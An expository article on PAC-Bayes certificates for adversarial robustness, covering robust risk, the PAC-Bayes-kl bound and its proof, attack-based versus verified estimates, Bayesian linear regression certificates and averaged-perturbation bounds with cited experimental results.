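# PAC-Bayes certificates for adversarial robustness and the role of the prior

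## Robust risk, PAC-Bayes bounds and what a certificate states

A PAC-Bayes certificate for adversarial robustness is an upper bound, computed from training data, on how often a randomized classifier will err on new inputs that an attacker has altered. The bound holds with a probability that the user sets in advance, often 95% or 99%. Such certificates combine PAC-Bayes theory with research on adversarial examples, which studies small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a trained model misclassify it. PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") that bounds the error on unseen data of a classifier drawn at random from a learned distribution. The bound depends heavily on the prior, a distribution over classifiers that the user must fix without looking at the data used to compute the certificate.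 If the prior is badly placed, the certificate is still valid, but the error rate it guarantees may be no better than that of guessing.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports certificates computed on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier is a convolutional neural network with about 4.8 million weights. Each prediction uses a fresh draw of the weights from a learned Gaussian distribution, and the output is the digit that the network picks most often under random noise on the pixels. The attacker may make any change to an image whose Euclidean length is below a radius R. For each R, the researchers used the training images to compute a number B such that, with probability at least 97%, the classifier's error rate on new digits from the same source is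 at most B, even if the attacker alters each digit in the worst way allowed. The remaining 3% is made up of 1% for an unlucky training sample and two further allowances of 1% for random sampling in the computation. The calculation uses no test set, and the guarantee covers all attacks within R, including ones not yet invented.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Let D be the unknown distribution that produces pairs of an input x and its label y, and let h be a classifier. The standard risk of h is the probability that it errs on a fresh pair:

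R(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ).

The robust risk at perturbation radius r is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes it err:

R_r(h) = Pr( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and h(x′) ≠ y ).

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) writes the same quantity as the expected value, over new input-label pairs, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation causes. Many papers call it adversarial risk. The label y stays fixed while the input moves, which assumes that r is too small to turn a real 3 into a real 8. The definition also depends on the norm ‖·‖, so a bound for Euclidean perturbations doesn't carry over to, say, rotations.

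The robust risk can be positive even when the standard risk is zero. For example, let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, let y be the sign of x, and let h output the sign of its input. The standard risk is zero because h labels every point correctly. With r = 0.1, the attacker can push every point within 0.1 of the origin across it. Those points have total probability 0.1, which is the robust risk. The two risks are equal at r = 0, and the robust risk never decreases as r increases.

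Nobody can compute either risk directly, because D is unknown. The empirical robust risk is the fraction of examples in a sample S of size m on which some allowed perturbation makes h err. Even this fraction is hard to compute for a neural network, because it requires the worst perturbation of each example, and an attack algorithm may not find it.

### One input or the whole population

Much of the literature on certified robustness concerns pointwise certificates, which give a different guarantee from the one on MNIST above. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a robustness certificate as a yes-or-no function of the input x, where a yes implies that the classifier's prediction is the same at every x′ within distance r of x. A no means only that the method could not prove this, so the prediction may still be stable.

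That definition does not involve the true label, so a classifier that outputs "cat" for every photograph has a pointwise certificate at every input. For a ResNet image classifier on ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that randomized smoothing, which adds noise and takes the most frequent label, certified about 70% of images. Certified accuracy, which also requires the right label, was about 56%.

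A population certificate is a number B(S), computed from the sample S, such that the robust risk is at most B(S) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a typical example in which the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 0.12 bounds the risk on new inputs. The probability is over training sets, so if many people each drew their own and ran the procedure, at least 99% of them would, on average, get a true bound. Neither number indicates which inputs fall among the errors, so the certificate doesn't help someone assess a particular image.

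The two guarantees are connected. One can run a pointwise method on each training example and count every example that it fails to certify or certifies with the wrong label. The fraction of such examples is an upper bound on the empirical robust risk, and a PAC-Bayes bound then extends it to unseen data. Mustafa and colleagues use this approach. Zargarbashi and colleagues' method also averages over future inputs, but it controls how often a low-compute certificate accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped.

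### Prior, posterior and the Gibbs classifier

PAC-Bayes bounds involve two distributions over classifiers, a prior P and a posterior Q. The user fixes P independently of the m examples used to evaluate the bound, and picks Q after seeing them. The names come from Bayesian statistics and are slightly misleading, because Q need not come from Bayes' rule and P need not express anyone's beliefs. A poorly chosen P loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

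The certificate applies to the Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh h from Q for each prediction. Its robust risk R_r(Q) is the average of R_r(h) over h drawn from Q. Here the attacker chooses the perturbation after the draw, knowing h. An attacker who had to choose before the draw could do no more damage and might do less, so the definition is conservative.

People often prefer a deterministic classifier, and the natural choice is the majority vote weighted by Q. If the vote errs at some perturbed input, classifiers with at least half the weight of Q also err there, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. Viallard and colleagues use this factor of two for risks averaged over perturbations, and the same argument applies to the worst case. The resulting guarantee is weak when the Gibbs bound is above a quarter, because the bound for the vote is then above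 one half.

What remains is a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under Q of the log of Q's density relative to P:

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( dQ/dP (h) ).

It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite when Q gives positive probability to a set to which P gives none. The order of the arguments matters. (Viallard and colleagues print the formula with P and Q exchanged, evidently a slip.)

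If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q picks a single one, then KL(Q‖P) = ln M. The same term appears in the elementary argument for picking the best of M candidates from a finite class, which Alquierூs introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds generalizes to infinite classes. A divergence of 5,000 therefore adds as much to the bound as a choice among e^5000 classifiers, a number with more than 2,000 digits. For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussians over the weights. If they have the same standard deviation σ in every direction and are centred at w₀ and w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²), and a divergence of 5,000 means that training has moved the centre a Euclidean distance of 100σ in weight space.

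### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Write kl(p‖q), in lower case, for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

Now take a sample S of m ≥ 8 independent examples from D, a loss between 0 and 1, a prior P independent of S, and a δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, for all posteriors Q at once,

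kl( empirical risk of Q ‖ true risk of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) credits this form to Langford and Seeger in 2001, with a slight improvement by Maurer in 2004. Much of the bound's practical value comes from the fact that it holds for all posteriors Q at once. This allows one to search for the Q with the best bound on the same data that certify it, with no penalty beyond the KL term, but the prior cannot be chosen using those data.

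The theorem applies unchanged to robust risk because its proof requires only that the loss for each classifier and example be 0 or 1. The robust loss is 1 if the classifier errs after the worst allowed perturbation and 0 otherwise. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, substitute this loss directly and then focus on making the empirical term computable.

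To turn the inequality into a certificate, call its right-hand side K and find the largest q for which kl(empirical risk‖q) ≤ K. There is no closed formula for that q, but a computer finds it at once. A cruder version comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², which gives

true risk ≤ empirical risk + √(K/2).

If m = 60,000, the empirical risk is 0.10, KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln(2√m/δ) is about 9.2, so K = 5,009.2/60,000 ≈ 0.0835. Solving kl(0.10‖q) = 0.0835 gives q ≈ 0.263. The certificate therefore guarantees, with probability at least 95%, a risk of at most about 0.26, compared with 0.10 on the sample. Pinsker's version of the bound gives 0.30. With everything else held fixed, the bound grows with the divergence as follows.

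| KL(Q‖P) | PAC-Bayes-kl bound | Pinsker version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| 500 | 0.144 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 0.164 | 0.192 |
| 5,000 | 0.263 | 0.304 |
| 10,000 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| 20,000 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.713 | 0.746 |

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than guessing, or when it exceeds 1. With two equally frequent labels, guessing is wrong half the time, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound reaches one half when the divergence is about 22,100. With ten equally frequent classes, guessing is wrong nine times in ten, and the bound reaches that level when the divergence is about 105,000. Mustafa and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous. That standard is lenient for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which stays below 1 for every finite divergence as long as the empirical risk is below 1.

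The confidence level hardly matters. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9 to a numerator of 5,009. The sample size matters a lot because the bound divides the divergence by the number of examples. With the same divergence of 5,000 but only 6,000 examples, the bound is 0.71. The empirical risk matters too, and an attack can raise it even if the posterior hasn't moved any further from the prior. If perturbations raise the empirical risk from 0.10 to 0.30 at the original sample size and divergence, the bound rises from 0.26 to just over one half, and the certificate no longer guarantees better-than-chance accuracy on two balanced labels.

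### Valid everywhere, informative somewhere

PAC-Bayes bounds are often called distribution-free, which can mean either of two claims, one much stronger than the other. A bound is *valid for every distribution* if it holds with its stated probability whatever distribution D produced the data. It is *informative for every distribution* if it is also non-vacuous for every D. The constant bound "risk ≤ 1" is valid for every distribution but never informative. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is also valid for every distribution, but its value depends on the empirical risk and the learned posterior's divergence from the prior, and D affects both.

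Deep learning has long supplied examples of bounds that are correct but vacuous. Classical bounds control the largest difference between true and empirical risk over the whole parameter space, and *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes how they become vacuous for large networks.

No bound can be informative for every distribution. If the labels are fair coin flips independent of the inputs, every classifier has risk one half, and a valid bound can fall below that with probability at most δ. A narrower question is whether one prior, fixed in advance, can yield a useful certificate on every distribution for which some classifier in the class has small robust risk.

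### Where the framework came from

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with randomized weights, using techniques that Langford and Caruana had described in 2001.

Bounds on standard risk have since become quite tight when part of the training data is used to train the prior. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports a bound of 2.28% on MNIST, against a test error of 0.82%, and one of 14.04% on CIFAR-10, against 11.33%. The divergences between posterior and prior are below 5 because nearly all the learning happens in pretraining, before the data used for the certificate are introduced. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid such priors because, they argue, for harder tasks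 the method then amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data. They also judge the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks to be significantly weaker than those from a held-out test set. Non-vacuous bounds on robust risk took longer, and Mustafa and colleagues presented the first for neural networks in 2023. On CIFAR-10 they too had to train the prior, because with a prior chosen without data their posterior did no better than random guessing.

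## How a PAC-Bayes bound on worst-case risk is derived and computed

The proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound uses two facts about the loss: it lies between 0 and 1, and for a classifier fixed in advance its values on different examples are independent. The robust loss has both properties. For a classifier h and an example (x, y) it is

ℓ_r(h; x, y) = max over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of 1[h(x′) ≠ y],

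where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The maximum of a set of zeros and ones is again 0 or 1. The attacker can move each input only inside its own ball of radius r, so the loss on one example doesn't depend on any other example. (An attacker with a single budget to spread over the whole sample would break this.) For a fixed h, the number of robust errors on m independent examples therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R_r(h).

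For one such h, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a tight bound. Alquier uses it to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is about 0.005 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. But the inequality doesn't apply when training selects the classifier for its performance on the same sample. The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound accounts for this selection.

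### The proof in three steps

Write R̂_r(h) for the empirical robust risk of h, and let

φ(h) = m · kl( R̂_r(h) ‖ R_r(h) ),

which is large when the risk of h on the sample is far from its true risk. The aim is to bound the average of φ under a posterior Q that may depend on the sample in any way.

The proof starts with a change of measure, which replaces the average under Q by an average under the prior P. For any Q that is absolutely continuous with respect to P,

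average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^φ under P ).

To see why, let w(h) = dQ/dP(h) be the density of Q relative to P. The average of e^φ under P is at least the average of e^φ/w under Q, because dividing by w undoes the reweighting, and classifiers to which Q gives no weight can only add to the average under P. Since e^φ/w = exp(φ − ln w), Jensen's inequality shows that its average under Q is at least the exponential of the average of φ − ln w. Taking logarithms gives the claim, since the average of ln w under Q is KL(Q‖P). The proof needs absolute continuity only to ensure that w exists. Without it, the divergence is infinite by definition and the inequality holds trivially. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) traces the formula to Donsker and Varadhan in 1983 and credits Bégin and colleagues (2016) with first setting out its role in modern PAC-Bayes proofs.

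The second step bounds Z, the average of e^φ under the prior P. Z depends on the sample, so we consider its mean over all samples of size m. Because P doesn't depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages and first compute the mean of e^φ(h) over samples for a single fixed h. This is where the proof uses the prior's independence. If someone had chosen P after seeing the sample, a classifier drawn from P would also depend on the sample, and its number of errors would no longer be binomial.

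For a fixed h with robust risk R, the probability of k errors is C(m,k) R^k (1−R)^(m−k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to pick k examples out of m. When k errors occur, e^φ equals (k/m)^k (1−k/m)^(m−k) divided by R^k (1−R)^(m−k). In the product R cancels:

C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k).

The remaining expression is the probability that a coin with heads probability k/m shows exactly k heads in m tosses, so it is at most 1. Since k can take m + 1 values, the mean of e^φ is at most m + 1 for any data distribution and any h. Maurer showed in 2004 that the sum is at most 2√m when m ≥ 8. At m = 60,000, this lowers the logarithm of the bound from 11.0 to 6.2, a small reduction compared with a divergence in the thousands.

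Markov's inequality completes the argument. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, Z ≤ 2√m/δ. Since Z doesn't involve Q, this single event covers every posterior at once, including one chosen afterwards. Combining it with the change of measure gives

average under Q of m · kl( R̂_r(h) ‖ R_r(h) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

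Because kl is jointly convex, the kl between the averaged risks is no larger than the average of the individual kl values. Dividing by m gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for the robust risk of the Gibbs classifier. The derivation does not depend on the norm, the architecture or the size of r.

Other moment bounds lead to other versions. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, study robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training while the training loss still improves. Their starting point is a bound for any worst-case loss between 0 and C and any fixed β > 0:

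true risk ≤ empirical risk + KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/β.

This bound allows bounded training losses that take values between 0 and 1, but the user must set β in advance. With 60,000 examples, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 5,000, the best β is about 49,000, which adds 0.20 to the empirical risk, the same as the Pinsker version. Xu and Zhang note that β usually scales with √m. The constant multiplying √m matters, because β = √m ≈ 245 would give a bound above 20 here.

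### Attacks underestimate the empirical term

In all of these bounds, the perturbations appear only in the empirical robust risk, which is hard to compute for a neural network. The usual way to estimate it is with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near x and takes small steps in the direction that increases a smooth substitute for the loss. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. If it reaches an x′ that h misclassifies, the robust loss is 1. If it doesn't, the loss may be 0, or the attack may have missed a misclassified point. The error rate under attack is therefore a lower bound on the empirical robust risk. Because the PAC-Bayes bound increases with the empirical risk, underestimating that risk makes the computed bound too low.

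Suppose that PGD fools the classifier on 10% of 60,000 training examples, that an exhaustive search would fool it on 20%, and that the divergence is 5,000 with δ = 0.05. Using the 10% rate gives a bound of 0.26 instead of the correct 0.39, and the user cannot detect the error from the calculation.

The lower figure does certify something narrower. If one fixes the attack algorithm and runs it separately on each example and each drawn classifier, the loss "h errs at the point where the attack ends" is also 0 or 1 and independent across examples, so the theorem bounds the error rate on new inputs under that same attack. The usefulness of this bound depends on whether real attackers will use that algorithm. Mustafa and colleagues criticize earlier bounds by Farnia and colleagues and by Gao and Wang for assuming that the attacker's strategy is known in advance, which they call a strong assumption.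 Xu and Zhang also use PGD in place of the inner maximum when they estimate the curvature of the loss. Such estimates are suitable for diagnosing training but are not certificates.

For a valid number, one needs a loss that is never smaller than the robust loss. A verifier, which is a method that produces pointwise certificates, supplies one if every example that it fails to certify with the right label counts as an error. Then

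loss under attack ≤ robust loss ≤ verified loss,

and the verified loss can go into the bound. A mistaken alarm makes the certificate looser but not false.

Exact verifiers translate the network and the ball into a mixed-integer linear program or a logical satisfiability problem, and they find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Mustafa and colleagues report that mixed-integer verifiers don't scale to large networks. Conservative verifiers solve a relaxed problem, but for expressive networks they tend to flag robust inputs as vulnerable. Mustafa and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which changes the classifier so that verification takes little computation.

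Running an attack and a verifier on the same sample shows where the certificate's looseness comes from. If the attack rate is 0.10 and the verified rate is 0.20, the certificate in the example above is 0.39, and a perfect verifier could lower it to 0.26 at best. The remaining looseness comes from the divergence and the sample size.

The average empirical risk over Q also needs an upper bound, because nobody can verify every network in a Gaussian distribution over weights. One draws N networks from Q and averages their empirical risks. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the exact average q satisfies kl(observed average‖q) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/N. Following Langford and Caruana, one inserts the largest q that satisfies this inequality into the PAC-Bayes bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. With 1,000 draws and δ′ = 0.01, an observed average of 0.10 gives an upper bound of 0.134,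 which raises the final bound from 0.26 to 0.31.

### Whether the attacker sees the drawn classifier

The robust risk R_r(Q) that the theorem bounds assumes an attacker who sees the classifier drawn for each prediction. It is the average of the maximum:

R_r(Q) = average over (x, y) and h of max over x′ of 1[h(x′) ≠ y].

An attacker who knows only Q must choose one x′ for the whole distribution. The risk is then the maximum of the average:

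M_r(Q) = average over (x, y) of max over x′ of Pr over h drawn from Q ( h(x′) ≠ y ).

M_r(Q) is never larger than R_r(Q). For any example and any allowed x′, the error of each h at x′ is at most the largest error of h anywhere in the ball. The average error over h at x′ is therefore at most the average of these largest errors. That second average doesn't depend on x′, so it also bounds the maximum over x′ of the first. Averaging over examples gives M_r(Q) ≤ R_r(Q).

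The gap can be large. Let Q be uniform over ten classifiers, each of which errs at a different single point of the ball around x. An attacker who sees which classifier is drawn always succeeds, so the average of the maximum is 1, whereas an attacker who knows only Q succeeds one time in ten, so the maximum of the average is 1/10.

The same comparison sharpens the factor of two for the majority vote. Whenever the vote errs at x′, classifiers with at least half the weight of Q err there too, so

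1[ vote(x′) ≠ y ] ≤ 2 · Pr over h drawn from Q ( h(x′) ≠ y ).

Taking the maximum over x′ and averaging over examples gives

robust risk of the vote ≤ 2 M_r(Q) ≤ 2 R_r(Q).

The vote is deterministic, so an attacker who knows Q knows the vote completely, and the weaker attacker is the relevant one. In the example with ten classifiers, the vote is right everywhere in the ball. Twice the maximum of the average error gives a bound of 0.2 on the vote's error, whereas twice the average of the maximum error gives 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

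Certifying M_r(Q) directly would therefore be better, but the three-step proof doesn't apply to it. The change of measure requires a function of one classifier averaged over Q, and in M_r(Q) the maximum is taken outside that average. Viallard and colleagues have the same problem with a finite set of sampled perturbations. They use the inequality above, so the empirical term in their bound is the average of the maximum.

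An attacker who sees the draw can also benefit from the randomness. A linear classifier outputs the sign of w·x, and a Euclidean perturbation of length r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖, so the robust loss is 1 exactly when y(w·x) ≤ r‖w‖ (counting ties as errors). Random noise in w makes the vector longer on average, so a perturbation of the same length can change w·x by more. Mustafa and colleagues prove a version of this for the hinge loss in six or more dimensions. With Gaussian noise added to w, the average worst-case loss is at least the loss the noiseless classifier would have if r‖w‖ were larger by a positive amount that depends on the noise level.

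### Closed-form maxima in Bayesian linear regression

Linear models are the main case in which the empirical term needs no verifier, because the inner maximum has a formula. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use this to derive certificates for a model that predicts a real number instead of a class. They assume that y = θ*·x + noise, where θ* is an unknown vector with d entries and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The loss of a parameter θ is the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is (y − θ·x)²/(2σ²). Under the worst perturbation of length at most r it becomes

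( |y − θ·x| + r‖θ‖ )² / (2σ²).

The attacker moves x by r along θ or against it, whichever makes the residual larger.

The prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction. The posterior density is proportional to the prior density times exp(−total robust loss on the sample). This "robust posterior" minimizes the expected total loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. Both densities are positive everywhere, so absolute continuity holds and the divergence is finite.

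The squared loss has no upper limit, so the binomial moment bound doesn't apply. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace it with a theorem of Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) for losses with controlled exponential moments. When the attacker has the same radius in training and at test time, the certificate on the expected robust loss is a sum of four terms:

- (1/2m) ln det U, where U = kI + (2τ²/σ²)XᵀX, k = 1 + 2mr²τ²/σ² and X is the matrix of inputs. It shrinks roughly like (ln m)/m.
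- (1/(mσ²)) times the minimum over θ of ‖Y − Xθ‖² + (mr² + σ²/(2τ²))‖θ‖², where Y is the vector of labels. This is the optimum of a ridge regression, that is, least squares with a penalty on the length of θ.
- ln(1/δ)/m.
- A constant A = 1 + (cd + v‖θ*‖²/σ²)/(1 − c), where v is the mean of ‖x‖² and c = 2τ²(v + r²)/σ² must be below 1.

(The printed theorem has the second term too small by a factor of k². A factor k that belongs in the numerator of the matrix formula stands in the denominator.)

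The constant A makes these certificates loose because it always exceeds 1 and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The derivation drops a factor exp(−loss) because it is at most 1, and what remains measures how badly random draws from the prior predict, which more data can't improve. A also increases with v‖θ*‖²/σ², so the certificate gets worse as the signal grows relative to the noise. Computing A requires σ², v and ‖θ*‖, which a user with real data would have to estimate or assume.

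Sabanayagam and colleagues checked the certificates only on synthetic data, with d = 5, σ² = 1/9, ‖θ*‖² = 0.5, τ² = 0.01 and between 10 and 10,000 training examples. With illustrative values of v = 1 and r = 0.1, A is about 7.6, and the whole certificate at 10,000 examples is about 8.7. The true parameter θ* has a worst-case loss of about 0.69 in that setting. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds may appear conservative.

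They also bound the robust loss of the ordinary Bayes posterior, which is trained without accounting for the attacker. This certificate contains the extra term dr²τ²/(σ² − 2mr²τ²), which is meaningful only when the number of training examples m is less than σ²/(2r²τ²). With the same illustrative values, the limit is 555 examples, and the certificate can't be used with a larger training set.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The moment calculation averages jointly over a single example and θ drawn from the prior. In the second step of the PAC-Bayes argument, all m examples share the same θ, so the proof requires the prior average of an m-th power, which can be far larger than the m-th power of the prior average. A single bound that held for every fixed θ would close the gap, but the squared loss has no such bound because it grows without limit in θ. The proof probably needs to be repaired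 before anyone relies on the certificates.

For real data, the paper reports test losses but no certificates. The seven regression datasets have between 393 and 20,640 examples and 5 to 11 features. With prior variance 1/d and r = 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the Bayes posterior on all seven. The difference was often small, as on Abalone (1.218 against 1.254) and Air Foil (1.2175 against 1.2194). With prior variance 1/100, the Bayes posterior did slightly better on Air Foil and Auto MPG.

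The abstract claims the first rigorous certificates for an adversarial extension of Bayesian linear regression. The paper later claims the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness. This broader claim is wrong, because Viallard and colleagues published PAC-Bayes bounds for averaged adversarial risks in 2021, and Mustafa and colleagues computed non-vacuous bounds on the worst-case risk of neural networks before 2025.

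## Averaging over perturbations instead of taking the worst one

The empirical robust risk is slow to compute because it requires maximizing over perturbations. In 2021 Viallard and colleagues removed the maximum from the risk. They drew perturbations at random and bounded how often these make a classifier err, so computing the empirical term only requires running the classifier on the perturbed inputs. The resulting certificate covers a weaker attacker. They also gave an inequality meant to extend the guarantee to the worst case, but it is vacuous for most real data.

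### Two relaxed risks

For each example (x, y), let ω be a probability distribution over perturbations ε of length at most r. It may be different for each example. The averaged adversarial risk of a classifier h is the probability that one random perturbation makes it err:

R_avg(h) = Pr( h(x + ε) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D and ε from ω.

The averaged-max risk uses n independent draws and counts an error if any of them succeeds:

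A_n(h) = Pr( h(x + ε_j) ≠ y for at least one j ≤ n ).

With one draw the two are the same. More draws can only help the attacker, and no number of draws beats the worst allowed perturbation, so

R_avg(h) = A_1(h) ≤ A_n(h) ≤ R_r(h).

The gaps in this chain can be very large. Let p be the probability that a single draw fools h on a given example. That example contributes p to the averaged risk and 1 − (1 − p)^n to the averaged-max risk with n draws, but it contributes 1 to the robust risk if any allowed perturbation fools h. Suppose p = 0.001 on every example. Then the averaged risk is 0.001, the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is about 0.095, and the robust risk is 1. Raising the averaged-max risk to 0.95 would take about 3,000 draws.

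Viallard and colleagues say the averaged risk may be too optimistic, so they introduce the averaged-max risk. They note that a larger n brings this risk closer to the robust risk. But it converges to the robust risk only if ω gives positive probability to the set of perturbations that fool h, whenever there are any, because otherwise they would never be drawn, however large n is.

Both relaxed risks lie below the robust risk, so an upper bound on either does not bound the robust risk without some further fact about the classifier. For example, if a single draw succeeded with probability at least 0.01 on every example that has an adversarial perturbation, the robust risk would be at most 1.58 times the averaged-max risk with 100 draws. Proving such a minimum for the trained classifier is again a verification problem.

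### The two bounds

The classifiers in the paper are majority votes for problems with two labels, −1 and +1. Each voter h outputs a number between −1 and +1, and the vote outputs the sign of the average under Q. The error of the vote jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly. Viallard and colleagues replace it with the linear loss

L(h; x + ε, y) = ½ (1 − y·h(x + ε)),

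averaged over voters drawn from Q. If the voters output only −1 or +1, this average is the weight of the voters that err. The vote errs only where the averaged loss is at least one half, so the factor of two from the Gibbs classifier applies here too, and the vote's averaged risk is at most twice its expected linear loss. The same holds for the averaged-max risk if one takes the worst of the n draws.

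Their first bound is on the expected linear loss under one random perturbation. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl( loss on the perturbed sample ‖ expected loss ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m.

This looks like the usual PAC-Bayes-kl bound, but the sample consists of mn perturbed inputs, n for each of the m original examples. The usual proof needs independent losses, and perturbed copies of the same example are not independent. Viallard and colleagues therefore use a theorem for dependent samples from *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009).

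The theorem represents the sample as a graph with one vertex per observation and an edge between any two observations that depend on each other. If one colours the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour, the observations of each colour are independent, and the ordinary argument works within each colour. The price depends on the fractional chromatic number χ, which is the smallest number of colours needed when a vertex may split its weight among several. For N observations, Ralaivola and colleagues obtain

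kl( empirical risk ‖ true risk ) ≤ (χ/N) · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((N + χ)/(δχ)) ).

Here N = mn. The n copies of one image depend on each other, so they need n different colours. These n colours are enough for the whole sample, because the i-th copy of every image can take the i-th colour. Substituting χ = n into the formula makes n cancel, which gives the bound above. So a hundred perturbations of each of 5,000 images still count as 5,000 observations. Extra perturbations make the empirical average less noisy but don't shrink the KL term.

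A simpler argument would also have worked. Averaging the loss over the n perturbations of each image gives one number between 0 and 1 per image, and these numbers are independent across images. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem then applies, with ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln((m + 1)/δ). At m = 5,000, this lowers the numerator by about 3.6, which hardly changes the bound.

The second bound, for the averaged-max risk, takes this simpler route, since the worst loss among the n draws is also one number per image. It uses the square-root form:

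expected loss ≤ average over i and h of max_j L(h; x_i + ε_ij, y_i) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

Here each voter is evaluated on its own worst draw, which requires computing the loss of every voter on every draw and can take a long time. Viallard and colleagues therefore give a second version, which is never tighter but can be optimized efficiently. It uses the worst draw against the vote as a whole and adds a penalty for disagreement among the voters about which draw is worst. For each image, let π be a set of weights over the n draws, summing to 1 and shared by all voters. The penalty is the average over voters of 1 − π(the voter's own worst draw). If all voters have the same worst draw, π can put all its weight on that draw, making the penalty zero. If their worst draws were spread evenly over 100 perturbations, the penalty would be 0.99.

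### What the experiments certified

The voters were small decision trees with soft branches. At each node, a tree takes a random half of the pixels, computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability of going left. The output is the average score over the leaves. Each of the six tasks had two classes. Three tasks came from MNIST (1 against 7, 4 against 9, 5 against 6) and three from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. About 7,000 images were used to train the trees and the prior weights, another 5,000 to learn the posterior and compute the bound, and about 2,000 for testing.

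The perturbations were more damaging than plain noise. Viallard and colleagues ran either projected gradient descent (PGD) or an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (IFGSM), which repeatedly steps in the direction of the sign of the gradient. Both attacks took 20 steps, within a Euclidean radius of 1 or a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel. They then added 100 samples of uniform noise between −0.01 and +0.01 to the result, giving 100 perturbations close to the endpoint of one attack.

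The attack targeted the majority vote under the *prior* because the theorem requires ω to be fixed before the posterior is learned. The paper describes its attacker as also knowing the posterior, but the perturbations in the certificate do not use that knowledge. The researchers chose the best prior from 20 training epochs based on performance on the certifying images, and accounted for this choice with a union bound over the 20 candidates.

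The table gives their results under Euclidean perturbations for votes trained against noisy PGD and then attacked with it, with each voter's output rounded to −1 or +1. Each of the two bounds is for a separately trained vote, and the last column is for the first vote. All bounds use δ = 0.05 and include the factor of two.

| Task | Averaged risk on test data | Bound | Worst of 100 draws on test data | Bound | Error under ordinary PGD |
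|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 7 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| 4 against 9 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.129 | 0.442 | 0.148 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.055 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Sandal against ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.227 | 0.096 | 0.299 | 0.103 |
| Top against pullover | 0.077 | 0.203 | 0.081 | 0.279 | 0.108 |
| Coat against shirt | 0.306 | 0.768 | 0.319 | 0.847 | 0.389 |

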